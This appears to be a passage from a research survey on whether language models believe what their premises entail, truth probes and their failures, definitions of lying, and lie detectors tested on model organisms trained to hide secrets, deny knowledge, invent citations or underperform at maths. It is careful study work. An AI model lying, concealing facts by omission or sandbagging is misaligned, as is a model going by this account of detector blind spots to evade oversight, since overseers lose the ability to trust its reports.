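The best argument that writing creates the belief is that there was no sign of it beforehand. Llama and Qwen gave the correct city no more probability than a random one. Balesni and colleagues also have a hypothesis about why writing helps. Training taught the models to produce "Hay" in answer to a question about Russ and, separately, to start from "Hay" when answering a question about a birthplace. The model may not be able to look anything up from the internal state that produces the name, but once it has written "Hay", it can read the name like any other input. If that is right, the written word connects two facts that nothing in the model connected before.

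Researchers could test this by changing the model's reasoning partway through, for example by replacing "Hay" with the name of someone else's spouse. If the model then gives the new person's birthplace, its answer depends on the written steps. If it still gives "Showing", it probably reached that answer another way.

For these four models, the second view is more convincing. The case of Napoleon's dishwasher is different because the adult has an answer ready, and these models did not. The first argument shows that they were *disposed to form* the belief, not that they already had it. Someone who would be heartbroken to learn of a friend's death is not heartbroken before hearing the news. The answer came from the model's own weights, but that doesn't mean the model already believed it, just as the student who worked out the consequences of some axioms without a textbook didn't already believe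 those consequences.

The verdict can differ for another model, even with the same premises. If GPT-6 Astra gives the right answer on its first token, it can make the inference without writing out the steps, so any steps it does write might only show that inference.

A model that gives a correct immediate answer may have connected the facts while reading the question, so the answer does not prove that it believed the conclusion beforehand. In the counting experiments, Opus 4 did much better when the prompt gave it 300 meaningless numbers to process, so in some cases it must have reached the answer during that extra computation, without writing out any reasoning.

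A model can believe something without having computed it before anyone asks. Recalling that Russ is married to Hay takes a pass through the layers, but we would still say the model believed it before the question came. A better test than prior computation is whether training stored a connection from the question's subject to the answer, or whether the model has to build one from separate facts. By this test, a model that learned a direct link between Russ and Showing from a shared document already believed the conclusion, even though the conclusion also follows from two other beliefs. A model that had to combine the facts believed the conclusion only afterwards, whether or not it wrote anything down.

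If the model had written, before replying to the customer, that batch 14 was at 12 °C, that the limit was 8 °C and that staff must therefore discard the batch, both views would imply that it believed the conclusion when it replied. If it replied immediately, the two views disagree. On the first view, the model already believed the conclusion, because a few lines of reasoning would have produced it. On the second, the model believed the conclusion only if it had stored it or had combined the facts silently while reading the customer's message. Neither process would leave a trace in the text, so researchers would have to look for evidence in the model's activations.

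## Truth probes and logical combinations of sentences

Researchers usually look for such evidence with truth probes. A probe gives a reading for any sentence the model processes, so in principle it could reveal a conclusion the model never wrote. But it would have to work on conclusions as well as premises, and early probes failed even when researchers only added "not" to a sentence.

### How a truth probe works

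For each training sentence, researchers record the activations $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical linear probe, which subtracts the average activations $\mu$ and computes

$$\text{reading} = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

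Training chooses $w$, the *truth direction*, so that true sentences get readings near 1 and false ones get readings near 0.

A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, but suppose a layer had only two. Two true sentences give (2, 3) and (4, 1), which average (3, 2), and two false ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). A simple method called *mass-mean probing* takes the difference between these averages, (2, 1), as the truth direction. The average of all four sentences is (2, 1.5). If "Staff must discard batch 14" gives (2.5, 1.7), subtracting that average leaves (0.5, 0.2). The weighted sum along the truth direction is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, and the reading is σ(1.2), or about 0.77.

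The probability a probe outputs need not be the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes.

### Training with and without labels

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained it on activations from OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B, using true and false statements about several topics, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They always tested it on a topic left out of training, to check that it had not just learned facts about animals or cities.

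This method needs statements that people can label correctly, which excludes many of the questions they would most like a model to answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, works as follows:

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
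2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", by minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

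The consistency term penalises a probe if its two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that term by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
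| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent across five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with misleading answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly.

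Each term in the formula covers only one sentence and its negation, so the method makes the probe's readings consistent within that pair but doesn't require them to be consistent across conjunctions or consequences. A probe could give 1 to the sentence reporting batch 14's temperature, 1 to the storage rule and 0 to their consequence, "Staff must discard batch 14". Its total penalty would still be zero if it gave the three negations the opposite readings.

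In an appendix, Burns and colleagues mention conjunctions as a way to tell which statements are true. The formula sorts statements into a true group and a false group but does not show which is which. If two statements are in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" gives a falsehood. The group that contains this conjunction must therefore be the false one. This assumes, rather than tests, that the model handles "and" correctly.

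The formula also rewards exaggerated confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that reads 0.6 and 0.4 would always get a lower penalty if it read 0.99 and 0.01 instead, whatever the model's credence is. An evaluator therefore can't use the probe's readings to tell a missed inference from an appropriate loss of confidence.

### The failure on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both probes for LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained very few negated sentences, so Levinstein and Herrmann made some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table gives the range across three layers for Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe:

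| Test sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, after training without negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training that included the originals and negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Herrmann and Levinstein later summarised the result for facts as a fall in accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth only in sentences without "not".

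The rebuilt version of contrast-consistent search did no better. Its penalty was very low, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In two of the three layers, its average reading was at least 0.97 for sentences without "not" and below 0.04 for sentences with it. It had kept the penalty low by detecting the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. Levinstein and Herrmann used short factual sentences, whereas Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer texts such as film reviews, so the result doesn't show that the original probes had the same fault.

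### Repairs for negation

Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets that included negations and conjunctions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), they argue that sufficiently large models do represent truth along a direction, and that mass-mean probing identifies this direction better than other linear methods. They also found that changing activations along it affected whether the model called a statement true.

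Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failure on negated sentences by separating a general direction, along which true sentences are always on the same side, from a second direction, along which the sides swap when a sentence contains "not". Suppose that in some layer, for a true sentence without "not", the general direction contributes 1 to the sum inside σ and the second contributes 2. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" learns to add the two, so true sentences get 3 and false ones get −3. For negated sentences the second contribution changes sign, so true ones get 1 − 2 = −1 and false ones get +1. The probe then misclassifies every negated sentence, which would explain how accuracy can fall below 50 per cent.

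Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it got nearly all the negated versions backwards. The general direction became dominant only in the middle layers, where the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. High accuracy on simple sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers have chosen a suitable layer.

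Whether a probe works on negated sentences also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on sentences without "not" and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of six topics for Llama 2 7B, on four for Llama 3.1 8B and on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is in the weaker models, not the probes. That may be only part of the explanation, because for Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. The standard for success was also low, since a probe only had to do better than chance at giving true sentences higher readings than false ones.

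### Conjunctions and intermediate results

Bao and colleagues also took probes trained on single statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat chance on every topic, though on several topics they did worse with "or".

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test closure. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to each of two true statements and 0.4 to their conjunction. Coherence requires at least 0.8 for the conjunction. But if the probe assigns 0.4 to every true conjunction and 0.2 to every false one, it still gets a perfect score for telling them apart. To test closure, researchers would have to compare the probe's value for each conjunction with its values for the two parts.

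Poulis and colleagues found a clearer limit with sentences that require counting, such as one saying that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on single statements about cities worked on conjunctions of two such statements, but did much worse on counting over five cities. Training a probe on lists of two cities didn't help. It scored 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the answer, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 did much worse on calculations with two or three operations.

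The conclusion about batch 14 also depends on the intermediate result that 12 °C is above the limit. A probe that works well on the temperature and the rule could fail on the conclusion for this reason alone. But Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights and did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions themselves. Larger models might store such results in a form that a simple probe can read.

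The truth direction can also depend on how researchers present a sentence and on its subject matter. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the truth direction in many layers was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that changing activations along the domain-specific ones affects answers much more. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. A probe trained on facts about cities may therefore be unreliable for a sentence about what staff must do with a batch.

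### Moving a premise along the truth direction

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes on inferences much like the one about batch 14. One of their questions is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt states that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, then gives either "December" or "June" as the answer. The premises support "December" and contradict "June".

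For Llama 2 7B, the probe readings reflected what followed from the text. A probe trained without premises gave answers an average reading of 0.50 when they appeared alone. When the prompt included the premises, the average rose to 0.78 for answers they supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. For a probe trained on prompts that included premises, these averages were 0.92 and 0.10.

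The readings also changed in response to text that should have made no difference. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the first probe's readings typically changed about as much as with the real premises. Unrelated premises had almost as large an effect. Training on prompts with premises roughly halved the problem. A rise in the reading for "Staff must discard batch 14" after someone mentions the temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model made an inference, unless an irrelevant sentence has a much smaller effect.

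The researchers then changed the activations instead of the text. In Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations for the premises backwards along the truth direction, as if the model had come to regard the premises as false, and took a reading for the answer along the same direction. Readings for supported answers fell by about ten percentage points at most, and readings for contradicted answers rose. This is the best evidence in this work that a model uses its representation of a premise's truth to assess what follows from it.

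But in the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the premises to the prompt had changed the readings by much more than ten points, so the truth direction is probably only one of the ways premises affect a conclusion. The premises were also in the prompt, next to the answer, unlike in the customer's conversation. In another model, Schouten and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning as an assistant makes the model more likely to treat statements in the prompt as true, even against its own assessment. A high reading may therefore show only what follows from the prompt.

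### Why choosing a closed probe proves nothing

Since the formula used by Burns and colleagues ignores consequences, it is natural to add a term for them. Let $t$, $r$ and $d$ be the readings for the temperature, the rule and "Staff must discard batch 14". Coherence requires $d$ to be at least $t + r - 1$, so the extra penalty could be

$$\max(0,\; t + r - 1 - d)^2$$

Readings of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 would incur a penalty of 0.60², or 0.36. Training on thousands of such inferences might produce a probe whose readings nearly always conform to them. It would be circular for researchers to cite this as evidence that the model's beliefs are closed, because they chose the probe for having that property.

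The extra term could even make the probe worse. Suppose the model believes the temperature and the rule but has not drawn the conclusion. The term would penalise a probe that correctly reported this, but not one that tracked something else, such as what a careful warehouse inspector would say, so training would favour the wrong probe.

Researchers can partly answer the circularity problem by testing the probe on types of inference they did not use to select it. For example, they could train it on "and" and modus ponens, then test it on inferences that rule out one of two alternatives. If its readings are consistent with those inferences too, the training did not force that consistency. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses material that would suit this test, with 30 forms of proof, each written out for 20 topics. The material also includes conclusions that don't follow,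 such as ones made by changing "some" to "all". These would expose a probe that gives high readings to everything. But the paper's probes assess whether a conclusion *follows* from the premises, and a model can judge that without believing the premises or the conclusion.

Testing with true premises has another weakness, because any accurate probe will give high readings to both the premises and their consequences, even if the model learned each one separately. False beliefs make a better test. Researchers could implant the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, as Slocum and colleagues did, and check whether the probe gives high readings to consequences that the training documents never mentioned.

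Even a probe that passed might not be detecting the model's own beliefs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the original formula perfectly. Let $p^+$ be 1 when a question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't, and let $p^-$ be the opposite. The two always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both penalties are zero.

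This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews, many probes learned to detect which word was there, and accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. When they instead added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

Requiring closure would rule out "Banana" and "Shed", since random words don't follow the rules of logic. Farquhar and colleagues accept that extra requirements would exclude such trivial features, but they expect the problem with Alice to remain, because a capable model can simulate what other people believe, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too. Burns suggests that there may be only a few roughly consistent features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing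 the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

### High readings for the premises but not the conclusion

Suppose a probe gives 0.95 for the sentence about the temperature, 0.95 for the rule and 0.30 for the conclusion, "Staff must discard batch 14". The model may not believe this conclusion, the probe may be poor, or the activations may contain no value for the conclusion.

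To check whether the probe is at fault, researchers can try it on similar sentences that the model has learned directly. If the training text contained the sentence "Staff must discard batch 9" and the model reliably repeats it, the probe should give that sentence a high reading. If that reading is also 0.30, the reading for batch 14 is no evidence about the model's beliefs. Researchers should also try probes at several layers and include negated sentences.

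If the probe passes, the model may not have assessed the sentence. Burns and colleagues note that their method works only when the model actively evaluates whether the input is true, and that it isn't clear when models do this. If the model hasn't assessed the sentence, the reading doesn't have to be 0.5, because a linear probe gives some number for any activations, and other features of the sentence may push that number down to 0.30.

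Researchers can look for a missing value by putting "Is the following correct?" before the sentence and using a probe trained on such prompts. If the reading rises to 0.95, the model can work out the conclusion when asked, but the probe showed no sign that it had done so beforehand. If the reading stays low and the model also answers "no", it probably lacks the belief. If the reading stays low but the model immediately answers "yes", it has represented the conclusion in a way the probe can't detect.

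## When an unstated conclusion makes a statement a lie

Suppose researchers could tell exactly when the model had combined the temperature of batch 14 with the storage rule. They would still have to decide whether it lied when it told the customer that it knew of no reason to discard the batch, because that depends on what counts as a lie as well as on what the model believed.

### Definitions of a lie

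*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common technical definition, on which a model lies if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. The paper notes that people ordinarily expect a liar to intend to deceive as well. It also requires the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, whereas some earlier researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model held the contrary belief in *any* context. Suppose the model tells an employee that staff must discard batch 14, but never draws that conclusion in its conversation with the customer. It lied to the customer under the broader definition but not under the narrower one.

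*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a weaker definition from philosophy, which requires only that the speaker makes a false statement she does not believe. On that definition, a model with no view about batch 14 lies if it falsely says the batch is fine, whether or not belief is closed under entailment. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) avoids assumptions about belief and lists failing to acknowledge disclosed information as one feature of deception.

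Any definition that mentions belief needs some closure. Suppose the model believes that the warehouse stored batch 14 at 12 °C and tells the customer that the batch stayed below 10 °C. Nobody would accept the excuse that it had never formed the separate belief that 12 is not below 10. The actual reply needs a similar small step, from "staff must discard batch 14" to "I know of a reason to discard it". The dispute is over conclusions that a model can reach only by combining beliefs, so "no closure" here means that the model does not automatically believe those conclusions.

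### Verdicts on batch 14

The table uses the definition of lying that does not require intent and assumes that the model believes both premises. Each row describes what copies of the model would do if researchers questioned them just before the reply.

| What the copies do | No closure | Closure under obvious inference | Full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm the conclusion at once when asked | Disputed: a lie only if the answer was ready before the question | Lie, but disputed | Lie, but disputed |
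| Derive it only when told to reason | Not a lie, but careless | Disputed: depends on what "obvious" means | Lie, but disputed |
| Never derive it | Not a lie | Disputed: a lie only if "obvious" means obvious to people | Lie, which is absurd |

A model might say immediately, when asked, that staff must discard batch 14. If a model need not believe everything its beliefs jointly entail, its earlier reply to the customer was a lie only if it already believed this conclusion, for example because its training text contained it. If it combined the temperature and the rule only when asked directly, it did not believe the conclusion when it wrote to the customer.

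Closure under obvious inference makes the reply a lie either way, which seems too harsh. Suppose a doctor knows that her patient is allergic to penicillin and that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, but at the end of a long shift she tells him that she sees no problem with amoxicillin. If a nurse asked whether the drug was safe for someone with his allergy, the doctor would immediately say no. She has made a dangerous mistake, but few people would call her a liar.

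A defender of closure can answer that the doctor did believe the drug was unsafe but wasn't lying, because she didn't intend to deceive anyone. That answer is reasonable, but researchers who leave intent out of their definition of lying can't use it. If they also count everything a speaker's beliefs entail as believed, they will classify careless speakers as liars. To avoid this, they can either require intent or count only beliefs that were active when the model spoke.

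If a model reaches the conclusion only when told to reason, whether it lied depends on the standard used to judge if the inference is obvious. The inference is obvious to people, but the model can't make it in a single forward pass. The single-pass standard is closest to what the model had available for an immediate reply, and by that standard it did not lie.

If the model never derives the conclusion, however long it reasons, its reply isn't a lie just because people find the inference obvious. The model had no way to reach the belief it supposedly contradicted. Full closure raises this problem for every kind of inference, and it would make every honest mistake in arithmetic a lie. A model that accepts the axioms of arithmetic and says that 37 × 48 is 1,786 would be lying, because the axioms entail that it is 1,776.

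### Carelessness and omission

A model can be at fault for a reply that isn't a lie. Even if it missed the conclusion, it should have checked the batch before it answered.

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker may assert whatever she believes or only what her evidence supports. The careless reply meets the first standard if the model believes it, but breaks the second. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested which standard language models follow. They described speakers in various situations and asked models which sentences each speaker could say. When the speaker's evidence supported a statement but she believed the opposite, the models chose the sentence that denied the statement. The models followed belief over evidence, so the careless reply would be acceptable by their own standard.

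Misleading by omission is a separate case. Suppose the model knows that staff must discard batch 14 but tells the customer only that the batch passed its visual inspection, which is true. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* notes that a speaker can deceive in this way without saying anything false. A lie detector should therefore not flag the statement, even though the customer is no better off than if the model had lied.

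Closure also matters when a model leaves out the temperature. Under the definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, the omission is deceptive only if the model considers it false that the batch is fine. A model that has not connected the temperature with the rule has no reason to think the temperature is worth hiding. If the temperature was in the prompt, *The Secret Agenda* would count the omission as a sign of deception whether or not the model has made that connection. This avoids the question of closure, but it no longer distinguishes a deceptive model from a careless one.

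### Evidence that a model believes what it denies

Recent studies of lie detection need a practical test of belief, and none of them was designed for conclusions that follow only from several facts together. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if any one of these criteria holds:

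1. *Evidence in the context.* The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
2. *Neutral elicitation.* Some pressure in the conversation leads the model to deny the statement, but the model reliably affirms it once researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
3. *Training.* The model predicts a body of training text well, and could not do so without having internalised that the statement is true.

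Suppose a tool result gives the temperature of batch 14 and the company's instructions say at what temperatures staff must discard a batch. Neither text says that staff must discard batch 14, so it is unclear whether the two together are "clear evidence" that they must. If they are, the first criterion includes closure under any inference that the person or program labelling the conversation finds clear. It also attributes the conclusion to the model whether or not the model took in either fact. The case is simpler if the model wrote the conclusion in its reasoning, because Hollinsworth and colleagues treat that reasoning as part of the context.

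Neutral elicitation works better for batch 14. Suppose the company's instructions tell the model to keep refunds low. Researchers could delete that line, leave the customer's vague question unchanged, and see whether the model now warns the customer. Since the question doesn't mention discarding the batch, the model can't get the conclusion from it. If the model gives the warning only when the refund line is gone, it probably withheld the warning under pressure.

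The main weakness is that pressure can stop a model from making an inference as well as from reporting it. A model under pressure to avoid refunds may never look up the temperature. In that case, the unpressured copy believes something the original does not.

Hollinsworth and colleagues apply this criterion to multiple-choice questions. They keep a question only if the model gives the same answer in all ten attempts, then add a hint that the answer key favours a different one. In one example, the model always gave the same answer about how the Middle and Upper Palaeolithic differed. Given the misleading hint, it noted in its reasoning that its usual answer was a strong candidate for the real one, and then argued for the other. This written reasoning directly supports saying that the model believed its usual answer. The ten neutral attempts alone would leave this less clear, because the model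 could reason in those too and might have worked out that answer only when no hint favoured another.

Closure fails most clearly under the training criterion. If the training text states the temperature in one document and the rule in another, a model can predict both perfectly without connecting them. Balesni and colleagues' models did this with invented spouses and birthplaces. Low training error would then show that the model had learned the premises, but not whether it had learned the conclusion.

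von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compare what a model says with its *default belief*, the view that it consistently states as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question under a neutral prompt and keep only questions that the assistant answers correctly. Then they have the model play a character who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who says that someone staged the Moon landing. They count such an answer as a lie even though it fits the character.

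To apply this test to batch 14, researchers would ask the ordinary assistant five times whether staff must discard the batch. If the facts are in the model's weights, it may combine them when asked directly and say "yes" each time. The test would then count the reply to the customer as a lie, even if the model had never made the connection in that conversation. If the facts were only in the customer's conversation, the ordinary assistant would have no view about the batch, and the test could not label the reply.

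von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition on grounds of safety, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. That is true, but it is equally true of careless replies. It is a good reason to catch false statements, and a weaker one for deciding which of them are lies by consulting a belief from another context.

Cooney and colleagues use the strictest test. They keep an example only if the reasoning the model writes before its answer contains a clear sign of the belief. A model that writes the temperature and the rule but never puts them together doesn't count as believing the conclusion. If the model writes that staff must discard the batch and then tells the customer that it knows of no reason to, that is very strong evidence of a lie. But the test also leaves out models that combine the facts without writing down the result, as the strongest models can.

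### A secret that shows up in French grammar

Cooney and colleagues do use consequences as evidence, though they reason from a conclusion back to a premise. They trained *model organisms*, models given a behaviour so that researchers can study it. Some learned that the user is a woman, others that the user is a man, and both kinds learned to deny knowing it.

The models write out their reasoning because of the same training, so what they write may not reflect what happens inside them. The researchers therefore also set tasks in which the secret mattered but the question did not mention it. One task was to translate into French a short passage in which the user says she went to the bakery and was pleased with the trip. A woman writing about herself in French uses *allée* for "went" and *contente* for "pleased", while a man uses *allé* and *content*. One organism chose the feminine forms, but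 when asked directly whether the user was male or female, it said it had no information.

The translation has the same structure as the batch 14 inference. The model combines a particular fact, that the user is a woman, with a general rule about French grammar. But the researchers can learn something from the translation without assuming closure. Suppose a model that holds the belief uses feminine forms 80 per cent of the time, and a model without it does so 10 per cent of the time. Each feminine answer then multiplies the odds that the model holds the belief by 8, and each masculine answer divides them by 4.5. So a model can miss some consequences and still give strong evidence of the belief over a dozen tasks.

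In tests outside the training data, organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the secret gender in 60 per cent of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78 per cent. Cooney and colleagues note that even a perfectly coherent organism would not reach 100 per cent, because the questions often had acceptable answers that did not depend on gender. In the test, an older organism that other researchers had trained to treat the user as a woman still assumed the user was a man 23 per cent of the time.

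The results are good evidence that the new organisms hold the belief in a form they can use. But their training examples already showed the model tailoring its answers to the user's gender. A model that had only read the storage rule and the temperature of batch 14 would have had no such practice combining the two.

### How detectors do on verified lies

Cooney and colleagues made 13 organisms in all, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly at maths. They tested four lie detectors:

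- a second language model that reads the whole conversation, including the reasoning
- a probe trained on honest and deceptive statements
- a new probe, called Did-You-Lie, that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?"
- a classifier that looks at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions

They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. They first tested the detectors on 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion weights, which they had prompted to lie about trivia. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

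The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the organisms than on prompted lies by the same underlying models. Their median balanced accuracy fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65, with Did-You-Lie the highest at 0.65. When the researchers instead gave an untrained model the gender secret in a prompt, Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, so the training itself seems to have made these lies harder for it to detect. The other two detectors were close to guessing even when the secret was in the prompt.

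The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the test was biased towards it because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which is what this detector looks for. They also acknowledge a wider circularity, since showing that a model is lying requires showing what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. A lie about a conclusion that the model had reached without writing it down would probably never get into the test.

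Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on the seven kinds of organism. Their median score was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie, on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks lies above honest answers.

### Why belief labels are hard to trust

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Like Dennett, they attribute beliefs to a system to predict what it does. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so an observer who knows two of the three can often infer the third. An animal's desires are usually easy to guess, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. The model might have said nothing about batch 14 because it missed the conclusion, or because it drew the conclusion and wanted to avoid a refund.

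Training a model to say false things doesn't remove the problem, because the training may only create a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without believing anything about them, and a model that learns to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice can do so without wanting Alice to believe them. Researchers also can't assume that a model believes a fact just because they trained it on documents that state it. They have to check with the same imperfect methods they would use for any other belief.

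Prompts can also change a model's beliefs when researchers only mean to give it a reason to lie. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make it give up the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Similarly, if the company's instructions said that all stock on sale had passed its temperature checks, the model might come to believe that batch 14 was fine. Researchers who asked a copy without those instructions to find out what the model believed would then label an honest reply as a lie.

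Written reasoning is better evidence, and Smith and colleagues accept it for current models. But if researchers base all their labels on it, they label as honest every deception that a model doesn't put into words. They also can't tell whether a detector that works on these labels is responding to deception or to the words that describe it.

Some beliefs may not be definite enough to label. In Smith and colleagues' example, someone arrives at the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. What he says and does fits many descriptions of his belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no deeper fact about which description is right.

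The example differs slightly from the batch 14 case, because "on the bed" goes beyond what the man said, whereas "staff must discard batch 14" follows from what the model affirmed. The man also seems to definitely believe some things that follow from his belief, such as that the keycard isn't in his hand. But the example suggests that even complete evidence about behaviour can leave open whether a model believes a particular sentence, and each item in a lie detector's training data still needs a label of "lie" or "honest".

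### What wrong labels do to a detector

Suppose a detector catches a share $t$ of real lies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest replies. Suppose also that a share $a$ of the replies labelled as lies are really honest, and a share $b$ of those labelled honest are really lies. If the mislabelled replies are otherwise typical, then

$$\text{measured balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b)(t - f)$$

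A perfect detector has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, and would score 1 if all the labels were right. Suppose an evaluator who assumes closure labels 100 missed warnings as lies, but in 40 of them the model had never connected the temperature with the rule. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$, the perfect detector scores only 0.80, because it correctly doesn't flag those 40 and the evaluator counts them as missed lies.

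Errors this large are realistic. Cooney and colleagues checked an existing dataset in which a model's wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told that a correct answer would do harm and it answers the same question correctly in harmless settings. The labels depend on the answer key, and the model used to check the key disagreed with it for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the supposedly honest answers. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score about 0.77. The checker also makes mistakes, so the true effect is uncertain.

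Training a detector on such labels is worse than testing it on them, because a detector trained on missed inferences labelled as lies may learn to flag any reply that conflicts with the records, and it will then misclassify careless errors as lies. von Klinski and colleagues found that existing probes had picked up other features in a similar way. In one test, the model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, and the correct answer broke this rule while a wrong answer followed it. Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions.

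The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator labels a reply honest unless the model wrote down the contrary belief, and 10 per cent of the replies labelled honest are lies about conclusions the model reached without writing them down. If the evaluator then sets a detector to flag only 1 per cent of the replies labelled honest, even a perfect detector will miss at least nine out of ten of these lies, because the evaluator counts catching them as false alarms.

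A detector's failure is sometimes a reason to doubt a label. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe scored only 0.63 on their ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, for the organism that hides its poor performance at maths. The score rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the organism doing a maths question badly. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the hidden goal. If so, its denials in that context were not lies, even though its written reasoning had mentioned the goal. But the example may instead have made an existing belief easier to detect. Without independent evidence of what the model believes, researchers can't both test the probe against the labels and use it to correct them.

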